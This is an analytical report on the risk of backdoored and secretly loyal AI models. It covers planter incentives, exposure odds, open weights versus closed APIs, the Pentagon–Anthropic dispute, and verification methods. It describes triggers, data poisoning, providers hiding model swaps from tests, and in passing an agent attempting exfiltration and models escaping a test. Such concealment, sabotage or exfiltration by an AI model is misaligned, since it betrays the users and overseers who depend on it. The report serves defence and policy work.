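A backdoor in a popular model would be most useful to a state that wanted to sabotage a few targets it couldn't easily reach in other ways. The company that planted it would usually gain little and would risk losing most of its business. Whether anyone would plant one therefore depends mostly on how badly a state wants it, given that the state has easier ways to spy.

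### What has to go right

The planter needs a worthwhile target to adopt the model, the trigger to reach the model there, and the harness to give the model enough authority to do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances are 10%, 50% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

- P(backdoor works against one target) = 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 1%

With a 1% chance of reaching any given organisation, a planter who cares about one particular ministry would almost always fail, but one who would settle for any of 10,000 similar organisations could expect to reach about 100. Broad targeting makes some success more likely, but each activation also gives somebody a chance to notice the backdoor.

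A developer that publishes weights can't choose who adopts them, but some valuable targets probably will, because Chinese models are now common in American companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. In August, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb said during a congressional investigation that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Harm can also spread beyond the organisations that install a model. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

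A backdoor's trigger has to be something the target already has, such as a company's own folder path, or something the planter can deliver in an email or a web page. Matsuoka notes that a backdoor may stay inactive forever if no trigger arrives. He also warns that an outsider could discover the trigger and use it. A state that planted a backdoor could therefore have it used against its own companies and agencies if they run the same model.

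What a backdoor could do depends on the access the harness gives the model. Weights on an isolated machine can't contact anyone, as Matsuoka argues, so a backdoor in a local chatbot can only produce misleading text, which has no effect unless a person acts on it. An agent in a sandbox could destroy the files there, but its owner could restore them from a backup. An agent with cloud passwords, shared memory and a messaging account could delete or send anything those permissions cover.

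Many people give agents this much authority without thinking about it. Matsuoka's example is OpenClaw, an agent framework with a tool that can create, edit or delete files. According to its documentation, sandboxing is off by default. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), CNAS's June assessment of Chinese AI, reports that millions of people in China connected OpenClaw to models such as Qwen in March 2026.

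Customers can take away some of this authority. DoorDash, the American delivery company, told the congressional investigators that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. The hashes can't reveal a backdoor that the developer planted before publishing the file, but distrusting the model's actions helps no matter who planted the backdoor.

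### The chance that somebody talks

A company caught planting a backdoor could lose its customers and be banned in several countries, and its employees could go to prison, as some Volkswagen employees did over the company's emissions software. If the model is open-weight, every customer also has a copy of the weights containing the backdoor, which could be used as evidence.

People can expose a secret even if no scanner finds it. Suppose that *n* people know about the backdoor and that each has the same independent chance *q* of revealing it in any year. The chance that it comes out within *t* years is:

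- P(exposed) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

If *q* is 0.5%, the chance of exposure over five years is about 12% with 5 people and 39% with 20. Over ten years, it rises to 22% and 63%. These figures cover only leaks. A separate 10% chance that outsiders would find the backdoor by technical means within five years would raise the five-year figures to about 21% and 45%.

The 0.5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Vetted intelligence officers may be much less likely to talk than engineers who change jobs every two years. At 0.05%, a group of 20 would have a 5% chance of exposure over five years. The formula also assumes that each person's chance of talking is independent of the others', although one bitter dismissal or police investigation could make several people talk at once. People who leave the company still know the secret, so the number who could reveal it tends to grow.

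One person can plant a backdoor, as Shankar did with BadSeek. A company that did so as policy would probably have to involve more people, including the executives who approve it, the staff who train the model and any evaluators who might otherwise report it. If a state took part, its officers would be involved too.

### Easier ways to get the same thing

A state would compare a backdoor with the other methods open to it.

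| Method | What the state gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking the target | Access to an organisation of its choice | Each target needs a separate effort, and defenders may throw the intruder out |
| Bribing an employee of the target | Access even to isolated networks | Recruitment is slow, and the employee may confess |
| Collecting data from a hosted service | Whatever customers type or upload | It misses everyone who runs the model on their own machines |
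| Keeping a software flaw secret | A way into any organisation that uses the software | Someone else may find the flaw and fix it |
| Planting a backdoor in weights | A dormant function in every copy, including copies on isolated networks | The planter depends on adoption, the trigger and the harness, and can't take the evidence back |

A hosted service is much simpler than a backdoor for ordinary spying, because its provider already has whatever customers send. Fedasiuk notes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, and that a start-up using the service to build a coding assistant sends pieces of its own code with each request.

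Hacking is also getting easier, partly because of AI. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November 2026, cite a CrowdStrike finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The hackers needed only access to a capable model, not a backdoor in their victims' models. China's vulnerability rules also give its intelligence service early notice of flaws in ordinary software.

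That leaves a backdoor with an advantage in a few situations, all of which favour sabotage over routine intelligence gathering. It could reach a network with no internet connection, where an agent might sabotage files or write faulty code without sending anything out. It could also affect many organisations at once, or reach careful customers who run a model themselves because they don't trust the hosted version.

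### A compelled company bears the loss

A company free to refuse would want enough payment to cover its risk. If, for example, exposure would cost it $50 billion and the chance of exposure is 12%, its expected loss is $6 billion, and a rational company would refuse a smaller payment. The $10 million that the NSA reportedly paid RSA would be much too little, though a company that misjudged the risk or acted out of patriotism might accept far less than $6 billion.

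A state that can compel the company doesn't have to cover that loss. The two decisions look like this:

- A willing company agrees if payment > P(exposed) × the company's loss.
- A compelling state proceeds if the backdoor's extra value over other methods > P(exposed) × the state's own loss.

The state can still lose a lot if a backdoor is discovered. The House committee chairmen who led the congressional investigation argue that Beijing is spreading cheap models to make other countries depend on them. If they are right, Beijing has a strong reason to avoid getting caught, because a confirmed backdoor in a Qwen model would also drive customers away from DeepSeek and Kimi. Washington has a similar interest in not getting caught. Fedasiuk describes a government programme to export American AI to partner countries, and few of them would join after finding an American backdoor.

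Governments sometimes accept heavy losses for their own companies. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use the models Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, most of the world lost access to both. Fable came back on 1 July, but Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The letter shows that a democratic government will privately order a leading developer to do something very expensive when officials see a security reason, although this order had nothing to do with backdoors and customers could see its effects at once.

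A company might also plant a backdoor for its own benefit, for example to weaken a competitor's software, but this is hard to justify commercially. A developer that wants to identify users who copy its models can do so on its own servers or in its apps, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, and can then remove the function.

### What the analysts disagree about

Fedasiuk treats backdoors as a serious supply-chain risk. He argues that nobody can inspect tens of billions of weights, so companies that build on Chinese base models inherit whatever those models contain. He calls this an established problem and cites the security company Protect AI, which found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. But those files came from many uploaders, and finding them doesn't show that any developer hid behaviour in its weights.

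He still opposes a general ban. He thinks it would be unenforceable because dozens of websites carry copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and it could also affect thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection with Chinese intelligence. He would rather require disclosure and automated scanning, and make somebody legally responsible for checking models. These measures would aim to deter casual attackers, since he doubts any certificate could guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

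Remler puts more weight on the Chinese political system, in which he thinks no company can refuse the Party. He argues that customers can't avoid the danger by running models locally, because a local copy of a DeepSeek model still repeats the Party's positions, is still easy to trick with malicious instructions, and may write insecure code. Those are good reasons for caution, but none of them requires a deliberate backdoor. He cites "extensive evidence of technical backdoors" in Huawei's products as a precedent, but that claim is stronger than Britain's years of examining them would support. He mostly recommends testing, including a public risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and a classified programme that would attack the models to find weaknesses.

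The American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton goes further and recommends blocking Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure, though it says its evidence does not show backdoors. In May 2026 it ran more than 2,800 trials on five models, some with prompts that made the user look like a US government developer. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities with those prompts than it did for a neutral user. MiniMax and DeepSeek models showed smaller increases. But the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below the American model, Claude Opus 4.6. A cautious buyer can defend the blocking policy, though Kimi's result suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to the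 quality of its code.

Critics of the restrictions mostly accept that backdoors are possible. Uren calls the congressional account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" because it is about problems that normal tests might miss, and he thinks any AI system might have such problems. He is more worried that American companies have no good cheap alternative. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, also wants America to compete in open models instead of retreating from them.

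Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues against a British ban. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, and argues that a ban would hurt them without making AI safer. Its main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an American company's models broke out of a test on American computers. The example is a strong argument that dangerous accidents can happen anywhere, but a weaker one about deliberate backdoors, because who could order a backdoor depends partly on which government has power over the developer.

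Companies on both sides of the debate have a financial interest in it. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that officials may emphasise possible backdoors and security flaws instead of imposing a formal ban. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted that such warnings would create enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies avoid the models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports, citing the New York Times, that Anthropic and OpenAI have privately lobbied for limits on their cheaper Chinese rivals. Microsoft and Google, which backed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, sell access to such models.

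### Models loyal to a leader or a company

Some researchers worry more about a powerful person inside an AI company than about spying. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive of the company that trained the model.

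Kwon and colleagues define secret loyalty more broadly than Banerjee and Aarne, whose definition covers only models that are loyal all the time. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that Kwon and colleagues place these models on two scales. One runs from a narrow trigger to a model that constantly judges for itself when to act, and the other from a single fixed action to whatever the model thinks would help. A model with a narrow trigger and one fixed action is an ordinary backdoor, while a model that decides for itself both when to act and what to do is more like a disloyal employee.

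Whoever a model is secretly loyal to could gain more as the model becomes more capable. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson (2026) imagines AI systems that do nearly all of a company's AI research. A secretly loyal one could tamper with the training of later models so that they share its loyalty. He thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a foreign government that subverted a widely used American model could gain considerable geopolitical leverage while the US government remained largely unaware.

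Automation could also make exposure less likely. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive could use AI research and hacking abilities to give AI systems loyalties that nobody else can detect. If AI systems did the work that now takes 20 people, perhaps only the executive would know. At the same 0.5% rate, the chance of a leak over five years would fall from 39% to 2.5%.

Current evidence is much more modest. Kwon and colleagues say that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models and get them past auditors who see only the outputs. They also mention a released model that regularly checked one person's views before answering some political questions. This appears to be xAI's Grok. According to a blog post that another study used as a test case, Grok consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering about Israel and Gaza. Users could see it doing so, so it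 is a poor example of a well-hidden loyalty.

In the other study, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) measured a subtler bias. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own makers than of the other companies. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this bias for Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 means wholly favourable to the maker and wholly hostile to everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15.

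The bias has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. Finke and Casper don't know whether any of the companies intended it, but it benefits the developer, and users would be unlikely to notice it in normal conversations. A slight bias like this is more tempting than a backdoor for a company with purely commercial motives, because it is useful every day and easy to explain as an accident.

### Whether bans without proof weaken deterrence

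The House committee chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, although nobody has confirmed a backdoor in any of these models. If governments punish honest and dishonest developers alike, a developer may have less reason to stay honest.

The expected penalty for planting a backdoor is roughly:

- Expected penalty = P(exposed) × what the company still has to lose

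A hypothetical Chinese developer has foreign business worth 100 units, 40 of them in the United States, and would lose all of it if a backdoor were exposed. With a 12% chance of exposure, its expected penalty is 12 units. After a complete American ban, it has only 60 units left to lose, and the expected penalty falls to 7.2. In this example, the ban would weaken the deterrent against backdooring models used by customers in other countries by 40%.

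A ban limited to government systems might take 2 of the developer's 100 units, so the expected penalty for a backdoor would hardly change. But it would remove the targets that a foreign intelligence service values most, so the gain from a backdoor would fall much more than the penalty. Narrow bans therefore probably reduce the overall incentive to insert one. The earlier order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies was a narrow ban. A general ban also protects the customers who obey it, but it burdens them far more.

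An honest developer's incentives also depend on whether it can get a ban lifted. It has a reason to hand over training records or allow inspections if doing so could win back customers, but not if the ban is permanent and based only on nationality.

### China's proposed export limits

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of the country's leading AI models. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that the draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and require a licence for other advanced models.

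ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covers weights as well as private source code. It applies to a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October.
- The model has at least two trillion weights, as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max do.
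- The model ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

The draft rules have large exceptions. They don't cover weights that are already public, which ChinaTalk thinks gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rules become final. They also don't cover access through apps and APIs, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, so companies can go ahead with exports once they register them. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

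The limits could make backdoors either more or less likely. Registration began immediately, before the rules were final, and the form asks who will receive the technology and what they will use it for. Officials would therefore learn about some leading models before foreigners got them, which would give the officials a convenient time to secretly request a backdoor. But Chinese companies may also keep more of their best models on their own servers. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. A state that wants foreigners' data would then have even less need for a backdoor.

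Ding and Anderson also report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models after the proposal. The two companies may have had their own reasons, since American companies had been restricting similar abilities for months. But the timing fits the view that Chinese companies respond to official signals before a rule takes effect.

The limits are slight evidence against a plan to spread backdoors through China's best open-weight models, because a government with such a plan would be unlikely to make those models harder to export. They are weaker evidence against such a plan for smaller models, which more customers can afford to run and adapt.

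### The more plausible versions

A backdoor aimed at a few targets is more plausible than one aimed at many, because each activation risks exposing it. If that risk is 1% per activation, the chance of exposure is about 5% after five activations and 63% after a hundred. A broad backdoor could reach more victims, but the planter may lose the use of it, and the developer may lose its reputation, long before it reaches most of them.

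By the same arithmetic, a backdoor is better saved for a crisis, when a state might accept the loss of a company's foreign business in return for disabling an enemy's systems. But an unused backdoor loses targets as customers replace their models. If half of the targets switch to a different model each year, only an eighth still have the original after three years. Whoever planted the backdoor would have to put it into each new release, giving outsiders another file to examine each time. Saving a backdoor for a crisis therefore makes most sense against organisations that rarely update their software, such as some factories and military networks. In peacetime, a state can get most of the same intelligence from hosted services and hacking at less risk.

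A backdoor planted by a few insiders on a state's instructions is more plausible than one planted as company-wide policy. Fewer people could reveal it, and the state wouldn't have to persuade a whole workforce to risk its livelihood. This holds for American, European and Chinese developers, although a Chinese executive would find it harder to refuse such a request.

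## Open weights and closed APIs compared

A customer who fears a dishonest developer is usually safer running open weights on its own machines than using a closed API. The developer can't change downloaded weights, read what the customer types, or secretly give one customer a different model. However, neither option protects against a backdoor that the developer planted before release. A closed API also protects better against some threats from outsiders.

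### What a hash proves

An open-weight model can't change after testing unless somebody replaces the file, and a cryptographic hash shows whether anybody has. The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code. The developer publishes the code for the official file, and the customer accepts a copy only if:

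- SHA-256(downloaded file) = published code

A match means the customer has exactly the file the developer released, which rules out the possibility that an outsider altered the weights and republished them. Repeating the check each time the model loads also detects a later swap of the file. Kaplan warns that a swap takes no hacking skill, because anyone who can write files to the machine can do it.

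A matching hash doesn't show that the file is harmless. A developer that planted a backdoor before release would publish the hash of the backdoored file, and every customer's check would succeed. As Kaplan notes, a customer who knows where a model came from knows who shipped it, but not what it does. A quantised or fine-tuned copy has a different hash from the original, so a customer who wants one must make it from the official file or trust whoever made it.

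If a model's weights have the same hash in June as in January, January's test results are still valid because the model is exactly the same. A date in June could still activate a backdoor that was already there in January, but the developer can't have added one since.

### Weights without training data

Outsiders can examine open weights with scanners and probes, or fine-tune them and see what changes. But without the training data, they usually can't tell where a behaviour came from.

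Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how much they disclose. Its *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which covers Qwen 3, starts with 16 questions about data. Alibaba earned a point on only three: which models generated its synthetic data, what that data was for, and how much data it used in total. It scored zero on web crawling, public datasets, licensed data and processing methods.

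The little that is known about Qwen 3's training suggests many possible sources for a strange behaviour. The model learned from 36 trillion tokens, including trillions generated by earlier Qwen models. Stanford CRFM says that Alibaba also appears to have a licensing deal with China Media Group, the state broadcaster, although Alibaba's own documents don't mention one. If Qwen 3 misbehaved, an outsider with all its weights would struggle to tell whether the cause was state media, an earlier model, a poisoned web page or deliberate training.

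Such secrecy also occurs among American companies and developers of closed models, and a developer can evidently publish weights while saying very little about how it made them. In the 2025 edition of Stanford's transparency index, Alibaba scored 26 out of 100, Meta 31, DeepSeek 32, OpenAI 35, Google 41 and Anthropic 46. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95.

### Unannounced changes to closed services

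The provider of a closed API can change the model, its system prompt or the filters around it at any time, and the customer sees only the answers.

The best-documented examples of such changes come from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the edit without asking. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but it didn't name the person responsible. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

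A third incident, in July, followed an update by xAI itself. For 16 hours, Grok echoed extremist posts and praised Hitler. xAI traced the fault to code around the chatbot, not to the underlying model.

In all three cases the weights stayed the same. One person with the right access could change how Grok answered millions of people by editing a few lines of text, which is far easier than training a backdoor. Users noticed because the effects were crude and public. They would have been much less likely to notice an edit that applied to one account. Publishing the prompts helps, but outsiders can't confirm that the published prompts are the ones in use.

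Some changes are accidents that the provider takes time to understand. In August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to misconfigured servers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic explained this and two other faults in September, after users had complained for weeks about poor answers.

Providers often sell versions of a model labeled by date, and a customer who chooses one avoids most planned upgrades. But the customer has to take the provider's word that the version doesn't change, and the provider will eventually retire it.

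### Testing which model a provider serves

Customers can test whether a service is running the model it advertises if they have a trusted copy for comparison. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to a service and to the official weights, then compared the two sets of answers. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from the official model and *Q* the distribution from the service, and let *k* measure how similar two texts are. The distance between the distributions is:

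- MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p′*)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q′*)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p′* are two answers from the official model, and *q* and *q′* are two from the service. If the service runs the official model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the distance is zero. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the best test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, such as quantisation and fine-tuning.

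Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's weights. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. A host may quantise a model to save money or configure it badly, so the mismatches don't prove dishonesty. But they show that renting an open-weight model from a host gives less assurance than running it oneself.

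A provider can also make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. If it serves the wrong model for a share *s* of requests, the distance becomes:

- MMD²(*P*, (1 − *s*)*P* + *sQ*) = *s*² × MMD²(*P*, *Q*)

Substituting the model on a tenth of requests therefore cuts the measured distance to a hundredth. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues studied such random substitution, along with providers that recognise a test and serve the advertised model for it. They found that text-only tests were weak against these tactics. Tests that used token probabilities worked better, but many providers don't reveal them.

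Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model, so customers can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. This can show that the model changed, but not why. A dormant backdoor would go undetected because it leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

### Data, targeting and repairs

An API provider receives everything its customers send and knows which account sent each request. It could route one ministry's account to an altered model while every auditor gets the normal one. The developer of an open-weight model can single out a customer only with a trigger, and the developer receives no data unless an agent sends it out, as Qwen tried to do in Cohere's sandbox.

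A closed provider can repair a fault for everyone at once, which is its advantage over open weights. But a dishonest provider could use the same power to remove a backdoor, and most of the evidence for it, as soon as anyone became suspicious.

| Question | Open weights on the customer's own machines | Closed API |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model change after testing? | Only if someone replaces the file, which a hash reveals | Yes, at any time and without notice |
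| Can outsiders examine it? | They can examine the weights, but usually not the training data | They see only its answers unless the provider gives them more access |
| Does the developer see the data? | No, unless an agent sends it out | Yes |
| Can the developer single out one customer? | Only with a trigger that the customer will encounter | Yes, by account |
| Can the developer correct a fault? | Only in a new release, which customers must choose to install | Yes, for everyone at once |

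### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic, an American developer, of posing the kind of threat that Washington usually attributes to Chinese companies. The fullest public record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, and the company refused to drop those two limits.

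On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it didn't, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk and forbid military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March.

The government's official justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would depend on a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". On 17 March he told the court that such interference was reasonably likely. A week later he no longer made that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings, the government warned that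 Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version of Claude.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that once the company hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see the prompts. He said that to change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies would test before approving. Ramasamy has an obvious interest in saying this, but the Pentagon was in a good position to contradict him and offered no evidence that he was wrong.

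Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. In her full decision of 27 August, she granted Anthropic most of what it wanted. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read. She also pointed out that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal.

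The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, apparently the same law DHS used against DeepSeek. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block tasks the Pentagon considers authorised. The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions made no difference.

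Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic objects that this reading would presumptively make every government contractor a supply-chain risk.

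On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court still hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

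Neither court identified a hidden function in Claude. The majority in Washington was concerned with restrictions that Anthropic openly announces, which are closer to China's published censorship rules than to a backdoor. The government's fear of a malicious update is technically sound, but it applies to every AI supplier. Judge Lin similarly wrote that many suppliers could add an unwanted function this way without detection if they wanted to.

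The designation would also have been an odd defence against a backdoor. The government told the California court that, under the designation, a contractor could still use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If Claude had been trained to insert security flaws, those flaws could have entered the Pentagon's systems that way.

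Anthropic kept Claude Gov's weights secret, but according to undisputed evidence, Anthropic couldn't change the deployed model or read its prompts. Other customers with enough bargaining power can therefore get some of the main benefits of open weights from a closed developer, though they still can't have independent researchers examine the weights unless the developer agrees.

### What technical remedies prove

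A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. It can produce a signed statement of which software it is running, a process called remote attestation. Apple uses this approach for AI requests that an iPhone can't handle itself. It publishes the software that its servers run, and the phone sends data only to a server whose signed statement matches a published version. If the statement also includes a hash of the weights, the customer can tell that the provider hasn't swapped the model, but not whether the weights contain a backdoor.

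Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics instead of special hardware to let a provider prove that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs up to 15 extra minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

Jin and colleagues propose a cheaper method, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune and run a closed model. It checks random samples of the work:

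1. The provider divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps.
2. It records the numbers at the edges of each block and sends the customer their hashes, so that it can't rewrite the record later.
3. After training, the customer chooses some blocks at random.
4. A TEE repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares the results with the record, allowing for small rounding differences.

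The customer never sees the weights, and the TEE never has to hold the whole model. The same procedure can check individual answers after training. If the provider tampered with a share *f* of the blocks and the customer checks *k* of them, the chance of catching it is about:

- P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the provider altered 1% of the blocks, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, but the chance falls to 3% if it altered only one in 10,000. A backdoor can require only a small change, as Shankar showed by altering a single layer to build BadSeek. Repeated audits improve the chance of detection, and a provider would have to explain even one altered block.

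AFTUNE assumes the base model is trustworthy, so it would certify fine-tuning even if the base model's weights were backdoored. Auditing pretraining in the same way could link a base model to a particular dataset. Somebody would still have to find the poisoned documents in that dataset, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to plant a backdoor.

Independent evaluators can look for backdoors if they have access to the company's records. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested how much such access helps. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which had only API access, failed. This was a single exercise, and the hidden goal affected ordinary conversations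 without any trigger, so a backdoor would probably be harder to find. The result still suggests that the Pentagon's tests, which relied on prompts, are weaker than inspecting the weights and data. Evaluators also depend on the developer to show them everything, and Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that even years of access can leave doubts.

Some organisations publish the weights, training data and code together, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models and Swiss universities did with Apertus in 2025. Anyone can search the data for a suspicious phrase, and the Allen Institute offers a tool that finds passages in OLMo's training data that match the model's answers. If the developer also publishes versions saved during training, outsiders can repeat the training from one version and check that it produces roughly the next one. They can't expect an exact match, because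 large training runs on many processors accumulate different rounding errors.

A fully open release is the strongest of these remedies against a dishonest developer, but it doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. A developer could leave a few hundred poisoned documents out of the published data, and outsiders would have to repeat the right part of the training run very precisely to notice the omission. The best-known fully open models are also much smaller than the leading open-weight ones, so a customer may have to give up some capability.

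### Which option suits which threat

Open weights clearly give better protection against a developer that later becomes dishonest or is compelled by a state. If the chance of either is 2% a year (an invented figure), a customer who uses an API for five years faces a risk of about 10%. Keeping the same downloaded weights for those five years exposes the customer only to the risk that existed when the developer released them. Each new version brings the risk back, but the customer decides when to install it and can test it first.

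Open weights also protect better than closed APIs against a provider that wants to read a customer's data or target one account. Kaplan warns that a disloyal agent can leak data wherever it runs, so the customer still has to block connections that the agent doesn't need.

Against a backdoor planted before release, both options are weak at first, but only open weights leave copies that outsiders can scan again later.

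A closed API protects customers better against outsiders who tamper with model files, because customers don't download any. Its provider can also respond more effectively when somebody discovers a trigger or a jailbreak. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and received no reply. Even an immediate fix would not have changed the copies already downloaded, whereas a closed provider could have blocked the method for all its users.

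The strongest argument for closed APIs is that an honest provider can monitor the model's behavior across all its customers. It could notice a rogue employee's backdoor that rarely activates, while a small firm running its own copy might see it once in several years and dismiss it as a mistake. A large provider probably also has better security staff than most of its customers. But this argument assumes that the company's leadership is honest, which a customer worried about a backdoor planted by the company itself doubts.

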